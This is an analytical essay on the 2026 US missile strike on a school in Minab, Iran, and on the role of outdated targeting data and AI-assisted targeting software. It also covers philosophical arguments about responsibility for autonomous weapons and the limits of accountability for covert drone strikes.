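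### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on Saturday, 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Saturday is a school day there. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security treats the Guard's buildings on that block as a lawful target, so the main factual question is why anyone thought the school was one of them.

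American records still listed the site as a military facility. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the Revolutionary Guard's compound, but by 2016 a barrier separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. A playground and sports markings appeared later, and the school ran a website. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a *Los Angeles Times* report, identifies the database as MIDB, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entries. An automated replacement, MARS, was years behind schedule. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter (Office of Senator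 Kaine, 2026) that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target after the analyst's warning.

The data's age explains only part of this. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the barrier and the separate entrance were visible in satellite images. Comparing it with a 2013 image could have shown that the site had changed. According to other reports, the record was more than ten years old. Both may be right if somebody attached a newer picture to an older description.

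The final chance to correct the record came shortly before the war. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. Analysts could not update every record, so they began with mobile targets and those that threatened American forces. This order was reasonable up to a point, because a missile launcher, unlike a building, can move overnight, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same.

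Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old records needed rechecking, and that commanders set the alerts aside, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. "It was obviously old info," one of the three said. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* adds that a senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list. Cohen later reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

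Military Times identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates its crew has entered. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* says fragments that Iranian state television photographed looked like parts of a Tomahawk, but that nobody could confirm they came from the school. Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles. The crew of a drone circling over the block might have seen children arriving that morning and called off the attack, a chance that a cruise missile's crew normally lacks.

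Counts of the dead vary. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Airwars, which looked for victims by name and reconstructed their family trees, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

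Other totals are higher. A letter from Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. But in March, Military Times reported at least 168 people killed in all, so someone may have misreported that total as the number of children. The prosecutor's itemised list and the count by name are probably the most reliable, and they differ by one.

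### Old data or too much trust in software

At first, in March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called a common kind of human error in war. A week later Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. They thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, since software that compares images could have detected the new walls, and a simple internet search would have found the school.

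This explanation has some historical support, since the CIA made this kind of error long before Maven existed. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that the databases had the embassy at an old address and that no review had caught the mistake.

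In September 2026 Bloomberg gave a different emphasis, citing sources who knew the unreleased findings of the Pentagon's own investigation. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on artificial intelligence as contributing causes. According to The New Indian Express, some military personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. If they skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, they made the kind of omission error that experiments on automation bias try to measure.

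Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in them, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned, but software can contribute to a mistake while working as its makers intended if its users believe it does something it doesn't. Without the training materials and the contract, it is hard to say whether Palantir or the military caused that belief.

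These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Old data caused the wrong classification, and misplaced trust in Maven may be one reason nobody corrected it. Bloomberg's account is the better guide to the investigators' conclusions, because Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, before the investigators had submitted their findings. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, who may find it convenient to blame a program or to protect one they intend to keep using.

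EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) goes further than other accounts, stating that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The New Indian Express, which summarises the same investigation, says only that the site's existing classification entered the system and that Maven helped to combine information and set priorities. Ranking a site near the top of a list may in some sense amount to recommending it, so the claim could be true even if Maven did not find the site. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not giving a firsthand account.

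Albergotti's description of the review also weakens the argument that AI would have caught the mistake. People normally check fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they request a computer comparison of old and new images of the site. The software would therefore have run only after a person already had doubts. No one has established whether anybody requested that comparison for Minab.

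### The questions nobody answered

According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Adding reviewers helps little when they all start from the same record. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the five reviews had a 50 percent chance of catching the mistake and used its own evidence, all five would miss it only about 3 percent of the time. If they all relied on the same database entry, they could all miss it as much as 50 percent of the time.

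The decisions behind the strike look different when one separates them:

| Question | Who or what settled it, as far as is known |
|---|---|
| Was the building military? | Analysts, years before the strike |
| Was it still military in 2026? | Nobody. Commanders approved the target despite a warning that the record was old |
| How important was it, and which weapon suited it? | Maven proposed answers for many targets, but its output for this one is not public |
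| Were there civilians inside? | Apparently nobody |
| Should forces hit over 1,000 targets on the first day? | Political leaders and commanders |
| Should someone fire? | A commander |

The second question matters most, and the answer came from an old human judgement that nobody had replaced, not from software. If CNN's account is right, the officer who approved the target decided to accept information that might be wrong. Officers apparently made that choice for several targets at once, without asking what each old record might have missed. They had a warning and the authority to refuse, so it would be misleading to say that a machine had taken the decision from them.

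Nobody seems to have been able to answer the question about civilians. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from the team reviewed the site. The Pentagon also has an optional process, called target vetting, to test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether anyone began vetting the site.

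Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. His criticism carries some weight because he helped bring this software into the armed forces. The shortage he described suggests why officers might have hoped that Maven would do the checking.

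The software's clearest contribution was probably speed. Maven helped generate and rank targets fast enough for commanders to attack more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. With slower tools, planners might have left a low-priority building on a naval base for later, and somebody might have looked at it again. But the software's speed did not make it necessary to skip the check. At one hour per target, 42 people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in three eight-hour days. Commanders could also have attacked the launchers first and left fixed sites with old records until analysts had checked them. They might have lost the advantage of surprise at some of those sites, but the buildings could not have been moved.

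The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that planners can set such platforms to flag old data and prompt further checks with recent images, so if the system used outdated data, the failure was preventable. CNN's later report suggests that the flags existed and that people overrode them. An officer in a hurry can dismiss an alert. A system that refused to list a target until somebody attached a recent image would be harder to bypass, but it would also take some discretion away from commanders, who might have a good reason to act on an old record when the threat is urgent.

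### The investigation and Central Command's changes

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that an American strike had hit the school, according to Cohen. The third stage, in which analysts would normally review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. An American official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage.

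The general who led that investigation submitted his findings to Central Command in April. The command kept them because, the same official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's sources said the command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, which commanders still attacking Iran could have used to avoid repeating the mistake. In October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The House and the Senate had both drafted provisions to force its release.

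The known changes since the strike are modest. Central Command refilled a few of the civilian-harm posts it had lost, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Cooper told Congress that the command was working to improve how it prevents civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject at its Tampa headquarters with technical experts and some foreign allies. None of this commits the command to checking a record's age before it approves a target.

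The Pentagon expanded its use of Maven. In March Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made it an official programme and pushed all the services to adopt it by September. Palantir later developed tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and search for information that should disqualify it. Such a tool might have found the school's website or the walls in the satellite images. It could have found the analyst's 2019 note only if someone had connected it to the system that held the note, and a commander would still have had to act on the result.

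## Does it matter morally that a human being decides?

The officer who approved the target in Minab could have refused it. Suppose instead that a drone over a mountain district fires without human approval after its software identifies the driver of a pickup truck as a militant commander. The identification is correct, and an official with the same evidence would have ordered the same strike. Either way, the driver dies and the same bystanders survive. Has anything been lost because no human being made the decision?

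Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in relation to autonomous weapons, which the CIA's drones are not. But each of their arguments depends on something that a human decision is supposed to provide, so we can ask whether the people who ordered covert strikes provided it.

### Who could fairly be blamed

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines that an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or because their deaths would frighten other soldiers. A pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

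Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He calls this the least we owe an enemy, and says that without it we would be treating them "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who is responsible and why the person was killed. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, as he thinks anti-personnel mines already do.

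He then considers three candidates for blame:

1. **The programmers** are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer took on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither intended nor foresaw. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
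2. **The commander** is the answer armies prefer, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage already answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target. The more a machine chooses for itself, the less its orders determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer who sent it.
3. **The machine** could be responsible only if we could punish it, and punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that others can take seriously. Destroying a robot would hardly satisfy the relatives. If it could suffer as a person does, its life would matter as a soldier's does, and the army would gain nothing by sending it to war instead of a soldier.

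Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. An army can declare the commander responsible anyway, but it then risks punishing him for something he could not control. Sending the machine is therefore unfair either to him or, if nobody is held responsible, to its victims.

This argument does not apply to the Predator, whose crew and commanders can answer for what they did. Sparrow also thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still close enough to artillery for the old rules to work. However, he saw a version of the problem wherever a person makes the final decision but relies on a computer's analysis. He gave the example of a fighter pilot whose screen marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the mark is wrong, it may be unclear whether we can still blame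 the pilot.

An official who approves a strike on a "courier" identified by a program is in much the same position. In her case, though, people chose the scoring rule and the cut-off, and somebody decided that a score was good enough evidence. Those people can be asked about their decisions, even if each bears only a small share of the blame.

### Control and tolerable risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim that commanders lack control. On his account, a commander controls a harm if, in similar situations, it would occur when she orders the weapon deployed and would not occur when she doesn't, even though the machine determines the details. He applies this only to commanders who really had a choice. In one of his cases, chance determines whom a killer kills, and the killer is no less responsible if he hoped to kill someone else.

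This seems right in many cases. A man who lets a vicious dog loose beside a playground cannot excuse himself by saying the dog chose the child. But the definition fits best when the harm follows reliably from the order. If a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers once in 10,000 missions, the commander who sends it mainly controls whether people face that risk. Whether she deserves blame then depends on how large the risk was, what she knew about it, and what else she could have done.

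Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, base their reply on risk. They first reject the comparison with child soldiers. When the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, abducted children and made them kill, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings. Handing a weapon to someone who cannot use it properly is negligent, as is letting a learner drive alone.

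Simpson and Müller then compare a weapon to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and the inspector probably is too. If the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is. For an autonomous weapon, regulators would have to set the standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Each would be to blame for deaths caused by their failure to do so.

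There could still be some wrongful deaths that are nobody's fault. A weapon might meet a justified standard and still attack one civilian for every 100 fighters. Simpson and Müller accept this, but they separate blame from responsibility. A company that sells a malaria drug knowing that a few patients will hallucinate may owe those patients compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug. Similarly, a state could owe compensation to the family of a man killed by a weapon that nobody was wrong to use. The family would then know who was responsible, though they might find the explanation of his death hard to accept.

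The civilians never agreed to run this risk, so Simpson and Müller ask when it is fair to impose it. They imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and compare several ways to protect them:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
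| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Policy G leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G, because the army's own soldiers would leave the battlefield and enemy civilians would be safer than with an all-human army. They require the weapon to endanger those civilians less than human soldiers would, and as little as the technology allows.

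The first condition needs to be stricter, because an average can hide a case of policy F. SKYNET gave a very high score to a phone that probably belonged to a journalist, because he travelled like a courier. Suppose that human soldiers would wrongly kill 1 in 1,000 of a district's 100,000 civilians, or 100 people. A machine would halve that risk for 99,000 of them but raise it to 1 in 50 for the other 1,000, such as journalists and traders, whose work makes them travel like couriers. It would kill about 70 civilians in all, fewer than the soldiers would, but those 1,000 people would be 20 times as likely to be killed as before. This would be wrong by Simpson and Müller's reasoning, so regulators would need figures for each group that the software might single out.

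The condition also assumes that a human army would otherwise be fighting in the same places. Joshua Andresen's objection to the claim that drones are precise applies here too, since without the machine there might have been no attack. Simpson and Müller acknowledge the related worry that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war, but do not claim to have answered it.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but they propose a different solution. A person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. This removes the unfairness to the officer, who has volunteered. But it does not give the relatives the reasons for the killing, because the volunteer may not know them. President Obama did something similar in 2015 when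 he took responsibility for a strike he had not personally approved, which had killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Such a statement is worth little unless the person who makes it faces some consequence.

These replies suggest that a true responsibility gap would be rare, at least for weapons that anyone is likely to build soon. The greater danger may be that people use the machine as an excuse. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence studies centre, says the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility. Even when there is a sound argument that a commander is to blame, his superiors may not blame him. An article summarised by Adam Mickiewicz University argues that philosophers pay too little attention to how real armies assign responsibility and to the incentives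 commanders face.

### Killing for the right reasons

Bradley Strawser, who had argued for a duty to use drones, later co-wrote one of the main arguments against autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so no program can reproduce it. Their second objection is meant to hold even if the first is wrong. A machine that always picked the same targets as a good soldier would still not pick them for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

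A person's reasons for killing might matter morally. A soldier who has always wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group might join a just war against an army drawn from that group and kill only people he may lawfully kill. Most of us would still find something badly wrong with what he does.

But soldiers also fight for pay, for their friends, out of anger, or because they were conscripted. If an angry soldier kills an enemy fighter in a lawful attack, his anger does not make the attack unlawful, and few people would say he should have held his fire. If killing were permissible only from the right motive, much of the fighting in even the most just war would be wrong. A hateful soldier disturbs us mostly because of his character and because he might kill others if he thought he could get away with it, whereas a machine has no hatred to act on.

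The second objection is more persuasive if it is about what would make the killer stop. An official who orders a strike because she believes the driver is planning a bombing has a reason to call it off when she learns that he is taking his wife to hospital, even if no one had anticipated that possibility. A program that fires because of a score will stop only if the new information changes the score.

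In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) give the example of a soldier who comes across an enemy bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The law may allow him to shoot, but he may still see a reason not to. They think people can learn this sensitivity from experience, but nobody can write it down as a set of rules.

A machine might still be able to match a person's choices, because modern systems also learn patterns that nobody wrote down. However, it would be very hard to check that such a system had learned to recognise what matters and not some feature that usually goes with it.

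Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects both this line of argument and Sparrow's because he thinks they rest on an incoherent idea of the weapon. One can put the difficulty as a dilemma. If the machine really makes decisions, we should be able to blame it and ask for its reasons, but if it only carries out decisions that people made when they designed and deployed it, their reasons are the ones that count.

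Sparrow could answer that children fall between these two cases, so machines might too. But foreseeable weapons look much more like tools than like children. Simpson and Müller suggest drawing the line where a system begins to choose its own goals, and a weapon with a fixed list of target types does not do that.

People's reasons can also be too general to protect anyone. A commander may have an excellent reason to send a weapon into a valley, but that reason does not explain why the weapon should kill a particular man there. The same is true of a crew who fire at a telephone because its number is on a list. If they do not know why the number is there, they cannot tell when the reason for the attack no longer applies.

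### Whether anyone considers the person who dies

In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified in that case. Christof Heyns, who succeeded Alston as the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly wrote in a 2013 report that machines lack both morality and mortality and should therefore not have power over human life and death. On this view, the man in the truck is entitled to have someone who understands what a life is decide whether to end his. Killing him by a process that cannot understand this would be an affront to his dignity, even if the process never made a mistake.

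In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) makes the related claim that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy fighters, or even convey disrespect. A published reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the weapons armies already accept are no different in this way.

Simpson and Müller add that what counts as disrespect depends partly on custom. They concede that many people feel a special horror at the thought of a robot hunting them, and might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human. But they expect the horror to fade as robots become ordinary, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Artillery is now familiar, and they think only a romantic about chivalry would call it unethical because it kills people at a distance.

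Custom may well determine whether a way of killing someone is an insult, but it doesn't change whether anyone thought about him first. In the same way, if people got used to computers that sentenced defendants without a hearing, those defendants would still have been denied one.

The comparison with artillery is harder to answer. A gunner who shells a trench knows what a human life is, but he doesn't consider any of the men in the trench individually. If the dignity argument requires only that the person who decides be capable of understanding the value of a life, the gunner meets the requirement, and so does an official who approves a file after 20 seconds. If the argument requires someone to consider the person who will die, much ordinary warfare fails to meet it, even when no software is involved.

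Signature strikes show the problem. The officials who approved them were human and could understand what they were doing. But at Datta Khel they did not know who the men were, so they could not ask whether any of them deserved to die for something he had done.

A signature strike does almost as badly as an autonomous weapon by the stricter standard. It does somewhat better because a crew who are watching can still notice a child, or feel that something is wrong, and hold fire if their superiors allow it. But an autonomous weapon could be sent to search for one named man after a panel had debated his case for a month. He would have received far more human consideration than the elders at the Datta Khel jirga did, even though no human being would choose the moment of his death.

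The demand for individual consideration seems strongest when a state picks someone out away from a battlefield and has time to think. An agency that can watch a compound for weeks cannot easily claim, as a gunner under fire can, that it had no time to learn who was there. The dignity argument therefore gives us a reason to object both to autonomous weapons and to officials who could find out who a man is but do not.

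### Whether machines would break the laws of war less often

In the example so far, the machine and the official make the same choice. Ronald Arkin thinks the machine might choose better. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes because they are frightened or angry or want revenge. A robot has no such feelings, and because it doesn't have to protect itself, it can hold fire until the target is certain. Simpson and Müller summarise his position as the view that using such weapons is justified if fewer people die as a result. They also cite the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who expects robots to be more dangerous to civilians than soldiers are.

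The Vincennes disaster partly supports Arkin. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members under great stress reported it as a descending F-14 fighter. But a remotely piloted drone already provides part of the benefit he describes, because its crew are not in danger. A fair comparison would therefore set the machine against a safe crew with the same sensors and advisory software, rather than against a frightened infantryman.

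Fear and anger also do not explain some of the worst known mistakes in the CIA's campaign. A machine without fear or anger could not have seen Weinstein and Lo Porto indoors from the same video either.

To test Arkin's claim properly, someone would need to do the following:

- Give people and machines the same situations and the same information. These should include wounded fighters, attempts to surrender, civilians who carry guns, and enemies who are trying to fool the machine.
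- Establish independently who the targets were, without counting unknown dead men as militants by default.
- Count failures to stop as well as mistaken decisions to attack, because a weapon can choose a lawful target and still fire after he has surrendered.
- Run enough trials to detect rare crimes. Suppose soldiers attack unlawfully in 1 of every 1,000 engagements. A machine would have to complete about 3,000 comparable engagements without a violation before we could be 95 percent confident that its rate was lower.

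Simulations could supply thousands of trials, but they would show only how the machine behaves in situations its testers thought of. A software update might also make earlier results obsolete. Simpson and Müller observed in 2016 that scientists and engineers had mostly contributed estimates or bare assertions to this debate about which side would be safer. The figures later published for the Maven software compared its ability to recognise objects with that of human analysts, but recognising objects is only a small part of obeying the law.

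If good evidence showed that machines killed far fewer civilians than people did, it would be hard to tell a mother living where the attacks take place that her children must face greater danger so that a human being could decide. But an army might be able to keep human control and still reduce the danger, by requiring a person to approve each attack and letting software block it. The software could then prevent some of the mistakes that people make when they are frightened or angry, without being able to launch an attack by itself.

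### When people run out of judgement

Wood and Rebera defend a more limited transfer of decisions to machines. They think an officer should normally not use an *opaque* system, one whose users cannot see how the inputs lead to the outputs. But they also think that tiredness, stress and a large number of decisions use up an officer's judgement. An officer who has none left will overlook things and make dangerous mistakes, so they say a nap is sometimes the right operational decision.

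They describe a commander watching an enemy mobilise aircraft and ground forces. She can cope with her current decisions, but not if the enemy opens a second front or begins sabotage behind her lines. Her colleagues are just as busy, and simpler, more predictable systems do not save her enough work. She may then let an opaque system take over a task, such as sorting surveillance data or launching interceptors when an attack meets set conditions. She could even hand over the whole targeting cycle for a limited class of targets, such as incoming missiles and drones. This frees her to use her judgement on other decisions.

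On this account, people remain responsible for the tasks they hand to a machine. An officer who does not understand the system should set tight limits on where and when it operates, or not use it at all. If he is a poor judge of his own limits, his superior should take the choice away from him.

The argument explains why handing over one decision might improve another. If a machine shoots down missiles, the commander may have time to ask who is in a house before she attacks it. But nobody can measure judgement as the argument seems to require. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of judgement that runs from 100 to 0, and say that someone who has delegated tasks should end the day close to 0, since otherwise she delegated too much. That would leave her with almost nothing for an unexpected attack in the evening. Other people may also notice that a commander is tired before she does.

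It also matters who created the workload. In their example the enemy sets the pace, but American commanders set it themselves on the first day of the Iran war and could have preserved human judgement by attacking fewer targets. CIA officials who spend months watching one house have even less reason to say they need a machine to decide.

### What people in nine countries think

Jungherr and colleagues ran their nine-country survey in January 2026, a few weeks before the Iran war began. They asked people how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the uses ranged from decision support to full autonomy. The lethal ones were:

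- identifying possible targets for future air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack during a battle
- a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention

In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones. Support also fell as automation increased, most sharply when a lethal system no longer needed a person. The public seems to share some of the philosophers' unease, but the average rating for that system fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive weapon on a battlefield, and people might be less tolerant of a machine that searches for a suspect in a village.

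People who believed AI is good for society were the most likely to support its military use. Each extra point on that measure went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses overall. It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but even there a favourable view of AI was about four times as strong a predictor. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected their country's rivals to have it too.

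These answers help show what governments could do without losing public support, but they are weak evidence about what is right. If people's approval of a weapon depends mostly on whether they like AI in general, their answers probably have little to do with whether the man in the truck is entitled to a human decision. The survey also did not cover Pakistan, Yemen or Somalia, where people are most likely to be in his position.

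## Who answers for a covert strike, and which rules require a human decision

If a missile kills a man in North Waziristan, his brother may never learn who decided to kill him. A machine may have made the choice, leaving nobody who can fairly take the blame, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. It is also possible that people made the choice and their government won't identify them.

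These problems need different remedies. A ban on autonomous weapons would not help the brother if an official in Langley approved the strike. Opening the CIA's files would not help him much either if they contained only a score that nobody could explain.

Secrecy explains nearly every known failure to hold someone accountable for a CIA strike. Officials approved the strikes on the jirga at Datta Khel and on the compound where Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto were held hostage, and they could have refused. They can answer for what they did, but nobody has made them do so in public. Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out that a machine has chosen a target, since only the agencies know whether a program like SKYNET ever put a man on a target list.

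### What Congress sees

A single presidential finding authorises a whole programme, so it can cover hundreds of strikes over many years. The House and Senate intelligence committees receive the finding, but they don't vote on it and cannot veto it. They can question officials in private and try to cut off the programme's funding.

For some years their staff also reviewed individual CIA strikes. Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the Senate committee, said it received the main details shortly after each strike. Its staff met officials monthly to review the records, and had held 35 such meetings by February 2013.

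The military's strikes did not get the same scrutiny. Kelly's *Congress Now Has Less Oversight of Drone Strikes* relays an Associated Press report from two years after President Obama's 2013 speech on drones. By then the CIA was carrying out about one strike a month, while military special forces were killing a senior militant in Iraq or Syria every two days. American officials told the AP that congressional staff no longer examined the details of each strike. Moving strikes from the CIA to the military made it easier for the government to acknowledge them but also removed a check by people outside the executive branch.

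That check was weakened by the staff's dependence on the executive branch for evidence about who had died. Feinstein said in 2013 that, by the government's figures, civilian deaths had typically been in single digits each year. The totals the government published later average 9 to 17 a year, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's average 54 to 114. If officials had recorded unknown men as militants, the staff would have struggled to detect it from the same records. They also couldn't tell the dead man's brother what they had learned, because it was classified. These private briefings have become more important since Trump ended the annual public casualty reports in 2019.

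### Why the lawsuits failed

American judges have dismissed the main lawsuits over drone killings without deciding whether the strikes were lawful. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen, asked a court to stop the government from killing his son. Judge John Bates ruled that the father had no right to sue on his adult son's behalf and that the decision belonged to the president and Congress.

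A drone strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011, and another killed his 16-year-old son Abdulrahman two weeks later. The family sued several officials. Judge Rosemary Collyer held in 2014 that a court could hear such a case, but that the law gave the family no way to claim damages from the officials personally.

Relatives of two Yemeni men killed in an August 2012 strike also lost in court. The men were Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that judges could not review the decision to attack. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the ruling, added a separate opinion in which she called congressional oversight a joke and asked who would check the power to order such strikes if judges did not. The family said that a Yemeni security official had given them $100,000 in a plastic bag, without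 an American admission or apology.

One lawsuit came close to testing whether software had put someone on a target list. Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist to whom SKYNET apparently gave a high score, sued in 2017 to have his name removed from any such list. Judge Collyer dismissed his claim because he could only speculate that a SKYNET score had put him on one. She let the case continue for Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said that five attacks in Syria had narrowly missed him. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that could damage national security, and she dismissed his case too. In 2021 an appeals court ruled that he had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the attacks. Both men needed government records to support their claims, but could not get them unless the claims first survived dismissal.

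Courts in allied countries were no more willing to intervene. Noor Khan, whose father died at Datta Khel, sued in London over intelligence that Britain had allegedly passed to the CIA. The Court of Appeal refused to hear the case in 2014 because doing so would have required it to judge American conduct. The bin Ali Jaber family also sued Germany, because signals for American drones pass through the air base at Ramstein. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in 2025.

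Requests for records have achieved more. The CIA at first refused to confirm or deny that it had documents about drone strikes. An appeals court rejected that answer in 2013 because the president and other officials had already discussed the strikes in public, but later rulings let the agency withhold the documents. Lawsuits by the *New York Times* and the ACLU also forced the government to release much of its legal argument for killing al-Awlaki and, in 2016, the 2013 rules on choosing targets. These documents show how officials justified such killings in general, but the files on particular strikes, which the brother would need, remain secret.

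The appeals court would presumably have dismissed the Yemeni family's case even if the government had admitted to the strike, because the judges thought the decision to strike was not theirs to review. So the government's acknowledging a strike doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for it.

### An acknowledged mistake in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American military drone fired a missile at a Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The United States was finishing its evacuation, and three days earlier a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The drone's operators and analysts had followed the Corolla for around eight hours. They believed that the driver was preparing another bombing for Islamic State and that the containers he was loading held explosives.

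He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers apparently held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, at first called the strike "righteous". *New York Times* reporters visited the house, talked to Ahmadi's colleagues and matched his movements to security camera footage. On 17 September, a week after the newspaper published its findings, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed only civilians.

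Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then investigated and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, in which people who expected a bomber interpreted innocent acts as a bomber's. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he said a viewer could easily miss the child. CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit. Said found no violation of law. He recommended that a separate group challenge the team's conclusions before such strikes.

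In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of two senior commanders and punished nobody. The Pentagon's spokesman said the process had broken down, but not because of negligence or misconduct.

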